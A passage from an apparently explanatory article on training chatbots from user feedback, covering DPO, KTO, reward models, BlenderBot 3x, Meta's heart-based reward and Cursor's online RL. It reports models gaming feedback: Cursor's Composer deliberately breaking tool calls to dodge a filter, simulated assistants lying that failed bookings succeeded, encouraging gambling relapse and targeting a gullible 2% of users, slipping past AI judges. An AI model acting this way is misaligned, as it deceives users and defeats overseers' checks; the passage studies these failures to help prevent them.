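With 20% of the corrections reversed, LiSA kept about two-thirds of its improvement over the original guardrail, while broad policies without an evidence requirement kept only a third. The evidence requirement accounted for much of this difference. With the same share of corrections reversed, LiSA's score fell to 0.854 when the researchers removed the requirement and was 0.883 when they replaced it with the simple success rate.

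The simulation was easier to filter than real feedback. Every report concerned a genuine failure, and a reversed correction only endorsed the guardrail's mistake. No simulated user complained about a correct decision, whereas crowdworkers disagreed with about half of the complaints about BlenderBot 3. The simulated errors were also independent. In practice, five users who share a misunderstanding or work together could push a false policy past the threshold.

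LiSA learns only from reported failures, so the 46 approving ratings wouldn't count against the pharmacist's report. But the pharmacist would have to wait for others to report the same error. In the example, a thousand people a month ask about hydralazine and one of them sends a report that identifies the error. At that rate, five reports would take five months, and 5,000 people would receive the wrong answer in the meantime. A reviewer could have confirmed the first report on the day it arrived.

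## How filtered feedback becomes training data

Suppose a reviewer has confirmed the pharmacist's report and the company has removed the 46 approving ratings. The company can now use the report for training in several ways. It can train the assistant to imitate a corrected answer about hydralazine and to avoid the original answer about hydroxyzine. It can also train on the two answers as a pair in which one is clearly better. Finally, it can combine the thumbs-down with thousands of other ratings to train a reward model, which then labels answers that nobody rated.

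### Imitating and penalising answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning on a corrected answer raises the probability of each token in that answer. This suits a confirmed correction because the example contains exactly what the model should have written.

Imitating whatever answers a company has stored is riskier, because the model learns to copy everything in them, including the parts users disliked. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the chatbot answers in WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations in which users reacted to the answers. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of the answers came from the much older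 GPT-3.5 Turbo, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

Developers can also lower the probability of answers that users rejected. For each token of a bad answer, the Cringe loss, which Meta used for BlenderBot, picks another token that the model was likely to produce at that point and trains the model to favor it. But lowering the probability of a bad answer doesn't show the model a better one. When Xu and colleagues gave a small model unsafe replies purely as examples to avoid, the model often produced incoherent messages.

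### Learning from pairs and single ratings

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rewards one answer and penalises another at the same time. Each training example contains a conversation x that ends with the user's message, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. The method tracks how much training has changed the probability of an answer y:

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training would give that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability according to a frozen copy from before training. At the start r is 0. It becomes positive if the answer grows more likely and negative if it grows less likely. Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for each pair is:

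DPO loss = −log σ(β r(x, y⁺) − β r(x, y⁻))

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the positive number β, and larger values keep the model closer to the frozen copy.

In the hydralazine example, y⁺ is the corrected answer and y⁻ is the one about hydroxyzine. Before training, both values of r are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the correct answer ten times as likely and the wrong one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49 with β at 0.1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two values of r, so it also falls if both answers become less likely but the wrong one's probability shrinks by a larger factor.

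Thumbs ratings don't usually come in pairs. A user sees one answer and rates it, and nobody rates a second answer to the same message. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss that needs only single ratings. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss depends on whether the user approved of the answer:

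KTO loss for an approved answer = λ⁺ [1 − σ(β(r(x, y) − z))]

KTO loss for a rejected answer = λ⁻ [1 − σ(β(z − r(x, y)))]

The symbols x, y, r, σ and β mean the same as before. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model now gives, so it measures how far the model has drifted overall. An approved answer lowers the loss only if its r rises more than this average, which discourages crude changes that affect all answers at once. Calculating z exactly would be slow, so the software estimates it by pairing messages with answers to other messages in the same batch.

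The weights λ⁺ and λ⁻ set how much approvals and rejections count. Products often collect far more of one than the other, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that make the approvals count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as the rejections. With ten rejections for every approval, for example, λ⁻ would be 1 and λ⁺ between 10 and 15. When they discarded 90% of the approved answers from one dataset and trained with such weights, the model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

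In another test, the researchers kept only one answer for each message, as in a product where users rate what they see. This removed 72% of the training data. The resulting model beat a set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. The labels in these experiments came from research collections of compared answers, not from clicks in a product, so the results show that the format of thumbs data is sufficient for training but not that the clicks are reliable. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the method to train models that write code.

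KTO doesn't protect against users who share a mistake. If all fifty hydralazine ratings stay in the data, the same answer appears 46 times as approved and 4 times as rejected. The fifty losses add up to a constant minus (46λ⁺ − 4λ⁻) σ(β(r − z)), so training makes the wrong answer more likely whenever 46λ⁺ exceeds 4λ⁻. If the weights λ⁺ and λ⁻ exactly balance approvals and rejections across the whole dataset, training makes an answer more likely whenever its ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down is above the product's average. Users of BlenderBot 3 gave about as many likes as dislikes, and in a product like that, training would strongly favor an answer with 46 likes and 4 dislikes.

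An example also loses influence as r moves far from z in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful when feedback is noisy, because training partly ignores a label that conflicts with everything else the model has learned. They acknowledge that training may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. The pharmacist's thumbs-down could be one of them, since the approving ratings would already have pushed the model toward giving that answer.

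### Using a reward model to label the rest

Most answers get no rating, so a company that trains only on ratings leaves nearly all its conversations unused. A reward model trained on the rated answers can score the unrated ones. Developers train it to score the preferred answer higher if the data are pairs, or to predict whether people would call an answer good or bad if the data are single ratings. The reward model can then label stored answers as ones to imitate or penalize in training, or score new answers during reinforcement learning, which usually also penalizes the model being trained for drifting too far from its original version.

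BlenderBot 3x is still the example of this process with the fullest public account. Meta produced it in 2023 by retraining BlenderBot 3 on conversations and feedback from that model's users. Both models are far weaker than current ones, but Xu and colleagues published the data and compared many ways of using it.

They had 94,428 thumbs ratings from users and 22,928 from paid crowdworkers, and set aside 16% of each for validation and testing. They trained reward models with 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on different combinations of these ratings. The filtered ratings are those left after per-user removal. The first column of results shows how often each reward model agreed with crowdworkers about whether a message was good, and the second shows how often it correctly separated safe from unsafe messages in a public test.

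| Training data for the reward model | Good or bad | Safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw user ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Filtered user ratings | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' and filtered user ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' and raw user ratings, plus public safety data | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Paid crowdworkers' ratings did much better than users' ratings, filtered or not, although there were only a quarter as many. Adding the filtered user ratings to the paid ones gained another 0.4 points but made the model worse at recognising unsafe messages. The comparison favours the crowdworkers because they also supplied the correct answers for the first column, and the test used only messages on which all three of them agreed.

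Xu and colleagues then tried different training recipes on a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot. They used the last reward model in the table unless noted otherwise, and the Cringe loss for bad answers. The second column below gives the share of new replies that the reward model classified as good. The third gives F1, which measures word overlap with replies from members of the research lab on a scale from 0 to 100.

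| Training recipe | Reward model's score | Overlap with expert replies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Added public dialogue data | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| Also imitated everything users wrote | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| Also imitated everything the bot wrote | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Also used raw user ratings | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Also used labels from a reward model trained only on user ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
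| Also imitated replies the main reward model called good | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Also penalised replies it called bad | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| Repeated this with the new model's own replies | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Training directly on users' raw ratings raised the reward model's score by about two points over the same recipe without them, but lowered the overlap with expert replies. Using those ratings to train a reward model, which then labelled the rest of the conversations, raised the score by nearly seven points. The larger gain may have come from labelling many more messages, smoothing out individual errors, or both. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

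In the last three rows, the reward model that supplied the labels also scored the results, so a chatbot that had learned its quirks would score high without being any better. The overlap with expert replies is a more independent measure, and it improved much less. The penalties also seem to have helped, since adding them raised the overlap from 16.6 to 17.5 while barely changing the reward model's score.

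Human judgement is stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues applied the best recipe three times to the full 175-billion-parameter model and had crowdworkers judge its replies in 213 conversations. The share of good replies rose from 85.3% for the original model to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after successive rounds. Part of the improvement came from people inspecting the mistakes. The reward model had failed to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, so the researchers added simple rules to detect them before the second round. They also ignored labels with less than 80% confidence.

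Users also preferred the new model overall. In 957 live conversations, they liked 3.47% of its messages and 2.12% of the old model's, while dislikes fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. Unlike the crowdworkers, they marked slightly more of the new model's messages as nonsensical or repetitive, but those figures are based on few ratings. The human tests compared complete training recipes, and nobody tested a full-sized model trained on raw ratings alone. The tests therefore show that the pipeline improved BlenderBot, but not how much of the improvement came from the reward model's labels.

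Meta also retrained the safety classifier, a separate program that replaced unsafe replies before users saw them. On messages from the public release, its score for finding unsafe ones rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The old classifier's low score was expected because it had already screened those conversations, so the unsafe messages that reached users were ones it had missed. The new classifier had also trained on annotated data from the same release. Its scores hardly changed on three older tests and fell from 86 to 79 on a fourth, made up of deliberately difficult messages. Retraining on real failures fixed them but didn't make the classifier better at detecting unsafe messages in general.

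### Hearts as a reward

Two years later, Meta used reactions from a far larger audience. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart to an answer. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly associated with users returning. When users gave hearts to a share of first-day answers that was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't show that answers that earn hearts bring people back, since people who already like the chatbot probably both give more hearts and return more often.

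Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the training set of a million examples included extra messages with hearts, raising their share to 10%. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, which treats silence as disapproval. The reward model still predicted group behaviour well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the rate at which users gave hearts across ten versions of the chatbot.

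Han and colleagues then tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on three reward models at once, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the best-scoring one. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight for hearts. In a live test, each version received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
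|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell, although the paper's introduction describes them as maintained. The version with the most hearts lost 16% of its helpfulness score and became more cheerful in tone. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often gave hearts at the end of a conversation. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every turn while the user was still writing. This is feedback gaming, behaviour that a model learns because it gets good ratings without serving the user.

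Han and colleagues also found that their reward model gave low scores to justified refusals. They tried to filter out such cases with a safety classifier, saw little improvement, and decided against heavy filtering, relying on the separate safety reward to compensate. The filter then matters less, but the outcome depends on the balance between rewards. That balance went wrong in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, when new signals weakened the main one. After that failure, OpenAI still described thumbs ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

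Another Meta team relied less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compared answers, and their choices supplied the main reward. The team also built models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation, but found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering. It used only two, thumbs-up and continuing, to help choose which answers the model should imitate. The team still considers it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

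Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased how many people used the characters, by up to 8.8%, and how much they used them, by up to 19.4%. These figures measure engagement, not whether people were better off. The exception was version 12, which reduced the amount of use by 2.9% in the live test, even though a reward model trained on users' conversations scored it higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any release. A reward model trained on internal conversations scored it higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to score well on the reward model instead of satisfying people.

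Nie and colleagues also found that reward models go out of date. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with the annotators on 72.5% of that month's test comparisons but only 57.2% of October's. A version retrained with the October data agreed on 72.1% of October's test comparisons. A company that keeps changing its model therefore needs fresh judgements of the new answers, because old feedback may concern mistakes and habits the model no longer has.

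### Learning from what users write next

A written complaint contains more information than a heart reaction, and developers can turn it into a preference pair for DPO. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a small Llama model to read users' follow-up messages in WildChat and rewrite the answers they were unhappy with. Each pair had the rewrite as the better answer and the original as the worse one. A reward model discarded any rewrite that scored lower than the original, and a further filter removed examples of low overall quality.

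A judging model compared the Llama model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers in held-out conversations. Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% before training to 52.0% after. When the researchers repeated the process without showing the model the complaint or the original answer, the win rate still reached 46.3%. About 70% of the gain therefore came from writing new answers, filtering them and tuning on the pairs, and the rest came from what users had said. User feedback might account for more of the gain in a real product, because the users here had complained about ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers had replaced with Llama's to avoid training on a competitor's text.

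Even feedback without a correction can be useful. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems and simulated users who only pointed to the step that seemed wrong. After the model was trained on its own repairs, its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Real users can also point out an error without correcting it, but the simulated users were more reliable because they relied on expert labels for each step.

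Filtering mattered a great deal in the main experiment. In a separate comparison, Jin and colleagues found a gain of 23.4 points with the quality filters and 2.5 without them. When Nie and colleagues filtered annotators' judgements, however, a reward model trained only on unanimous choices was no more accurate than one trained on a single randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair. Both were about 71% accurate. The two findings are probably compatible, because annotators' disagreements over which answer is more engaging partly cancel out, whereas a poor rewrite labelled "better" directly teaches the model something bad. Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

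Kleine Buening and colleagues dispense with both the reward model and the label. Their method gives the model the user's next message and checks how it would have changed the previous answer. For each token of that answer, the training signal is:

log [probability of the token after seeing the next message / probability before seeing it]

For example, a user might ask for a yes or no, get "YES, water is wet", and reply that they wanted only one word. The extra words become less likely once the model has seen this complaint, and training then makes them less likely even without it. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

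The method costs little because it needs no judge, but the gains were modest. Training on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations raised it to only 50.7% and lowered the model's score on difficult math and coding questions from 14.0% to 13.4%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the difficult questions.

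The method can also adapt a model quickly to one person. With a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and when the user's preference reversed, the model adapted to the new one. This speed would help someone who wanted to steer the model towards harmful behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, so a company using it would still need a filter that screens users as well as messages.

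### Retraining several times a day

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has shortened the cycle from months to hours. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing, so nearly every suggestion produces feedback without anyone filling in a form.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* illustrates the reward with simple numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

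This kind of training needs feedback on the current model's suggestions, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the total number accepted rose by only about 1%. Programmers benefited mainly from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

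Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions. In a live comparison, the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. An edit staying in the code is better evidence than a thumbs-up because the programmer has had a chance to run it. However, edits with hidden security flaws may stay in the code too.

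The short cycle leaves little time for people to notice a problem. OpenAI monitored its flattering update for about two days before deciding something was wrong. A product on Cursor's schedule could go through nine more versions in that time. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than in simulated tests, and that every attempt to cheat points to a fault in the training system that engineers can repair.

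In the first of two such attempts, Composer exploited the filter itself. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because the filter would then discard the example and Composer would avoid the bad mark. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

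In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Such questions are often sensible, so a reviewer reading a single conversation might have approved of them. Cursor noticed the problem because it was monitoring how often the agent edited code, and it changed the reward when that rate began to fall.

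## When ratings reward flattery and manipulation

Composer's needless questions cost programmers a little time. A chatbot that learns from ratings in the same way could do more harm, because its users often can't check what it tells them. The argument that it will do so has four premises:

1. A rating records whether the user approved of an answer when they rated it.
2. An answer can win approval without serving the user.
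3. Training makes whatever wins approval more common.
4. Filters don't remove the examples that teach this behaviour.

The first premise is almost true by definition. The other three are claims about people, training methods and filters, and some have stronger evidence than others.

Sycophancy, deception and feedback gaming are different but can overlap. If a user says they feel fine and will stop taking hydralazine, a sycophantic assistant praises the decision. Deception means giving someone a false belief, as when an assistant claims to have booked a flight although the booking system returned an error. Feedback gaming is behavior a model learned because it earned positive feedback. Meta's chatbot said goodbye in the middle of conversations because goodbyes earned hearts, which was feedback gaming even though it deceived nobody. The false claim about the flight is also feedback gaming if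 the model learned it from ratings. If a model already had a habit of agreeing with users before anyone rated it, that habit is sycophancy but not feedback gaming.

### What wins approval

Anthropic's user ratings give the most direct evidence for the second premise. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to search Claude conversations for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs about reality or make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Severe risks of distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

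Ratings stayed above average even when the conversation showed that the user had adopted a false belief. They fell well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and these users often expressed regret. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings when they recognise the harm. It is unclear whether the harmful behaviour caused the approval, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer.

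A rating can also mislead when the user is sincere and unharmed. Nie and colleagues list several reasons why Meta's models for predicting thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct reward for its AI characters:

- Users tend not to rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Like hearts, thumbs-up often come at the end of a conversation, so the predictor favours flattering farewells.
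- The ratio of likes to dislikes differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can do well by recognising the activity.
- The predictor relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest answer.

### How training amplifies a preference

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when the third premise holds. They consider an ideal form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which maximises reward while penalising changes from the original model. This training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(kr), where r is the answer's reward and k is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

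Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model endorses it with probability p and otherwise corrects it. Let A be the average of e^(kr) over the endorsing answers and C the average over the correcting ones. Training then changes the probability of an endorsement by:

p(1 − p)(A − C) / [pA + (1 − p)C]

Sycophancy rises exactly when A is greater than C. If the model initially endorses the belief 20% of the time, and every endorsement earns one point more than every correction, training raises the rate to 40% with k = 1 and to 65% with k = 2. If the model initially endorses the belief 0.1% of the time, training with k = 1 raises the rate to only 0.27%, because p(1 − p) is very small.

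Repeated training can overcome that protection. If each round starts from the previous model and the reward gap stays the same, the odds of an endorsement are multiplied by 2.7 each round. After seven rounds, the model that began by endorsing the belief 0.1% of the time would endorse it about half the time.

Corrections can lose even when they earn higher rewards on average than endorsements. The exponential gives great weight to extreme rewards, so a few endorsements with very high scores can make A larger than C. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they tried.

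### The Williams and Carroll experiments

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers repeatedly train a model on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and created four settings where they expected problems.

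| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What won good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support while tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encouragement to give in | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | A flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, made with a tool that always failed | Not hearing about the failure | To hide the error |
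| Action advice | Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | An opinion on a disputed topic | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round, the model in training talked with simulated users, who scored its replies from 1 to 10. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played these users in three of the settings, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the scores in the action-advice setting. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups with KTO, which learns from single ratings, and repeated the process with the new model until the scores stopped rising.

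At first the model behaved well almost everywhere, although it gave some harmful action advice and already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a woman with a gambling problem was thinking of taking and selling medicines from the pharmacy where she worked. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

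In the booking setting, users couldn't see the assistant's calls to the booking tool, and they tended to give low scores when it admitted an error. The assistant learned to avoid admitting errors, often by saying the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip or kept asking for details as if it had never attempted a booking. The user would eventually discover the lie, but only after giving the good rating used in training.

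The researchers repeated the training with three Gemma 2 models, and problematic behaviour rose significantly in those too, even in the largest (27 billion parameters).

They also asked a model trained on therapy conversations to write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and often expressed a willingness to manipulate people for their own benefit. A monitor that read this reasoning might catch the manipulation, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. A monitor that looked only for hostile intentions would also have found few.

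### Singling out two per cent of users

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour. That is plausible for bookings, where users can't see the failed tool call, but much less so for therapy, where many people would welcome an honest warning. Williams, Carroll and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the assistant encouraged a harmful habit, and the others did not. The assistant also received a short description of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

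When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell. Treating the groups differently earned the most approval, since the majority would have given lower ratings if the model had encouraged everyone.

The model could identify gameable users even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable, and the researchers made colour preference the only difference between the two groups' descriptions. The model learned to target users who liked red and spare those who liked blue. It could also use the conversation itself to distinguish the groups. When both groups began with identical messages, the trained model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and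 20% of those with the others.

Products with a memory feature give models similar information. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 released models with messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. The profiles were synthetic, and the study measured agreement rather than deliberate targeting, but it shows that models already adjust how much they agree based on information about the user.

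### Safety data and AI judges

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix general safety examples into every round of training, drawn from two public datasets of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. This did little to stop harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the training data. One likely reason is that the model learns from general examples to refuse obviously harmful requests from anyone, but learns from the ratings to make exceptions for particular users.

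Their other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation before training and filter out those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried giving it a simple instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

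In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a lie, because a good travel agent might ask the same question. The judge let many of these conversations through, even though it could see the failed tool calls and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

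The filter failed differently in therapy talk and political questions. There it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. Among those, users still prefer the most encouraging answers, so several rounds of training can lead the model to behavior that the judge was meant to prevent.

An AI judge may also favour answers because they agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user is factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with judges that emphasised one of 20 such values or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9%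 of cases when the judge emphasised the value and 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite. The gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 3 points.

That gap is modest, and the researchers deliberately chose values likely to produce it. When they picked 20 values at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment doesn't show that AI judges usually cause sycophancy. But a company that asks its judge to reward warmth should check whether it also rewards agreement with false claims.

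Correcting the scoring may not be enough either. Nie and colleagues kept their reward model from rewarding emojis by removing them all from the answers before it scored them. The chatbot's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations. Flattery in those turns might persist in the same way.

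### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave their trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the user asks a quiz question and suggests an answer. In the other, the user asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution and may say they like it or wrote it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

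Training often left the test scores unchanged, even when every simulated user was gameable. When only 2% were gameable, the therapy model scored the same as before training. None of these tests includes a dependent user who wants permission to start drinking again, so the conditions that trigger the behaviour never arise. Adding safety data improved the test scores without solving the problem in therapy conversations, so a company that relied on the scores would have concluded that the problem was solved.

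Later tests look for manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether participants changed their beliefs or made different decisions with real stakes. Such experiments could reveal a model that manipulates people in general. They could expose a model that targets 2% of users only if the participants included such people and the model had the information it uses to recognise them.

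The company that trained the model can check for manipulation more easily than an outside tester, who usually doesn't have the conversations used in training. The company can run the new model on similar conversations and compare its answers to different groups of users. It may still miss subtle steering, since the AI judge in the booking experiment missed it even when reading the conversations that contained it.

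### Simulated users and real ones

The main objection to these experiments is that no real person took part. The researchers wrote instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, so the results may only reflect those instructions. Real users are also less consistent and leave most replies unrated, whereas every reply in the experiments received a score.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that lead to better ratings. They reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how common it is. The 2% result supports this reply, because manipulation could then emerge even if only a small minority of users reward harmful answers. They add that repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite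 a study in which training taught models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. Paid evaluators should be harder to manipulate than users, since the model usually has no information about them.

The reply shows convincingly that this can happen, but not how large the risk is. A minority has to reward the harmful behaviour often and consistently enough for training to pick it out from millions of other ratings. The experiments made this easier by covering one kind of conversation at a time and using raters that followed a script. The objection is also weaker where companies train on simulated users. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, describe a growing body of research that presents this approach as promising.

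Kongsilp's experiment with customer-service agents nearly replicates the booking result, but its customers were also simulated. Cursor's experience involved real users, and Composer's needless questions resemble the booking assistant's changes of subject. Cursor caught the questions by counting edits, but unnecessary encouragement is harder to count.

More recent remedies mostly limit how strongly training optimises for approval. Nie and colleagues did this by keeping their thumbs predictor out of reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising during preference tuning, while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. To apply it, a company has to recognise when the user's belief is false, which neither the users nor the assistant could do in the hydralazine example. The penalty also doesn't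 remove sycophancy that the model had before preference tuning.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy preference tuning causes. In pre-training, a model first learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, usually followed by preference tuning. Many researchers have blamed preference tuning for sycophancy because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

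Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had published saved copies, or checkpoints, from each training stage. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez test measures how often a model agrees with the user's opinions, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures how often a model protects the user's self-image when giving personal advice, for example by validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise. In the table, higher scores mean more sycophancy.

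| Test | Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
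| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

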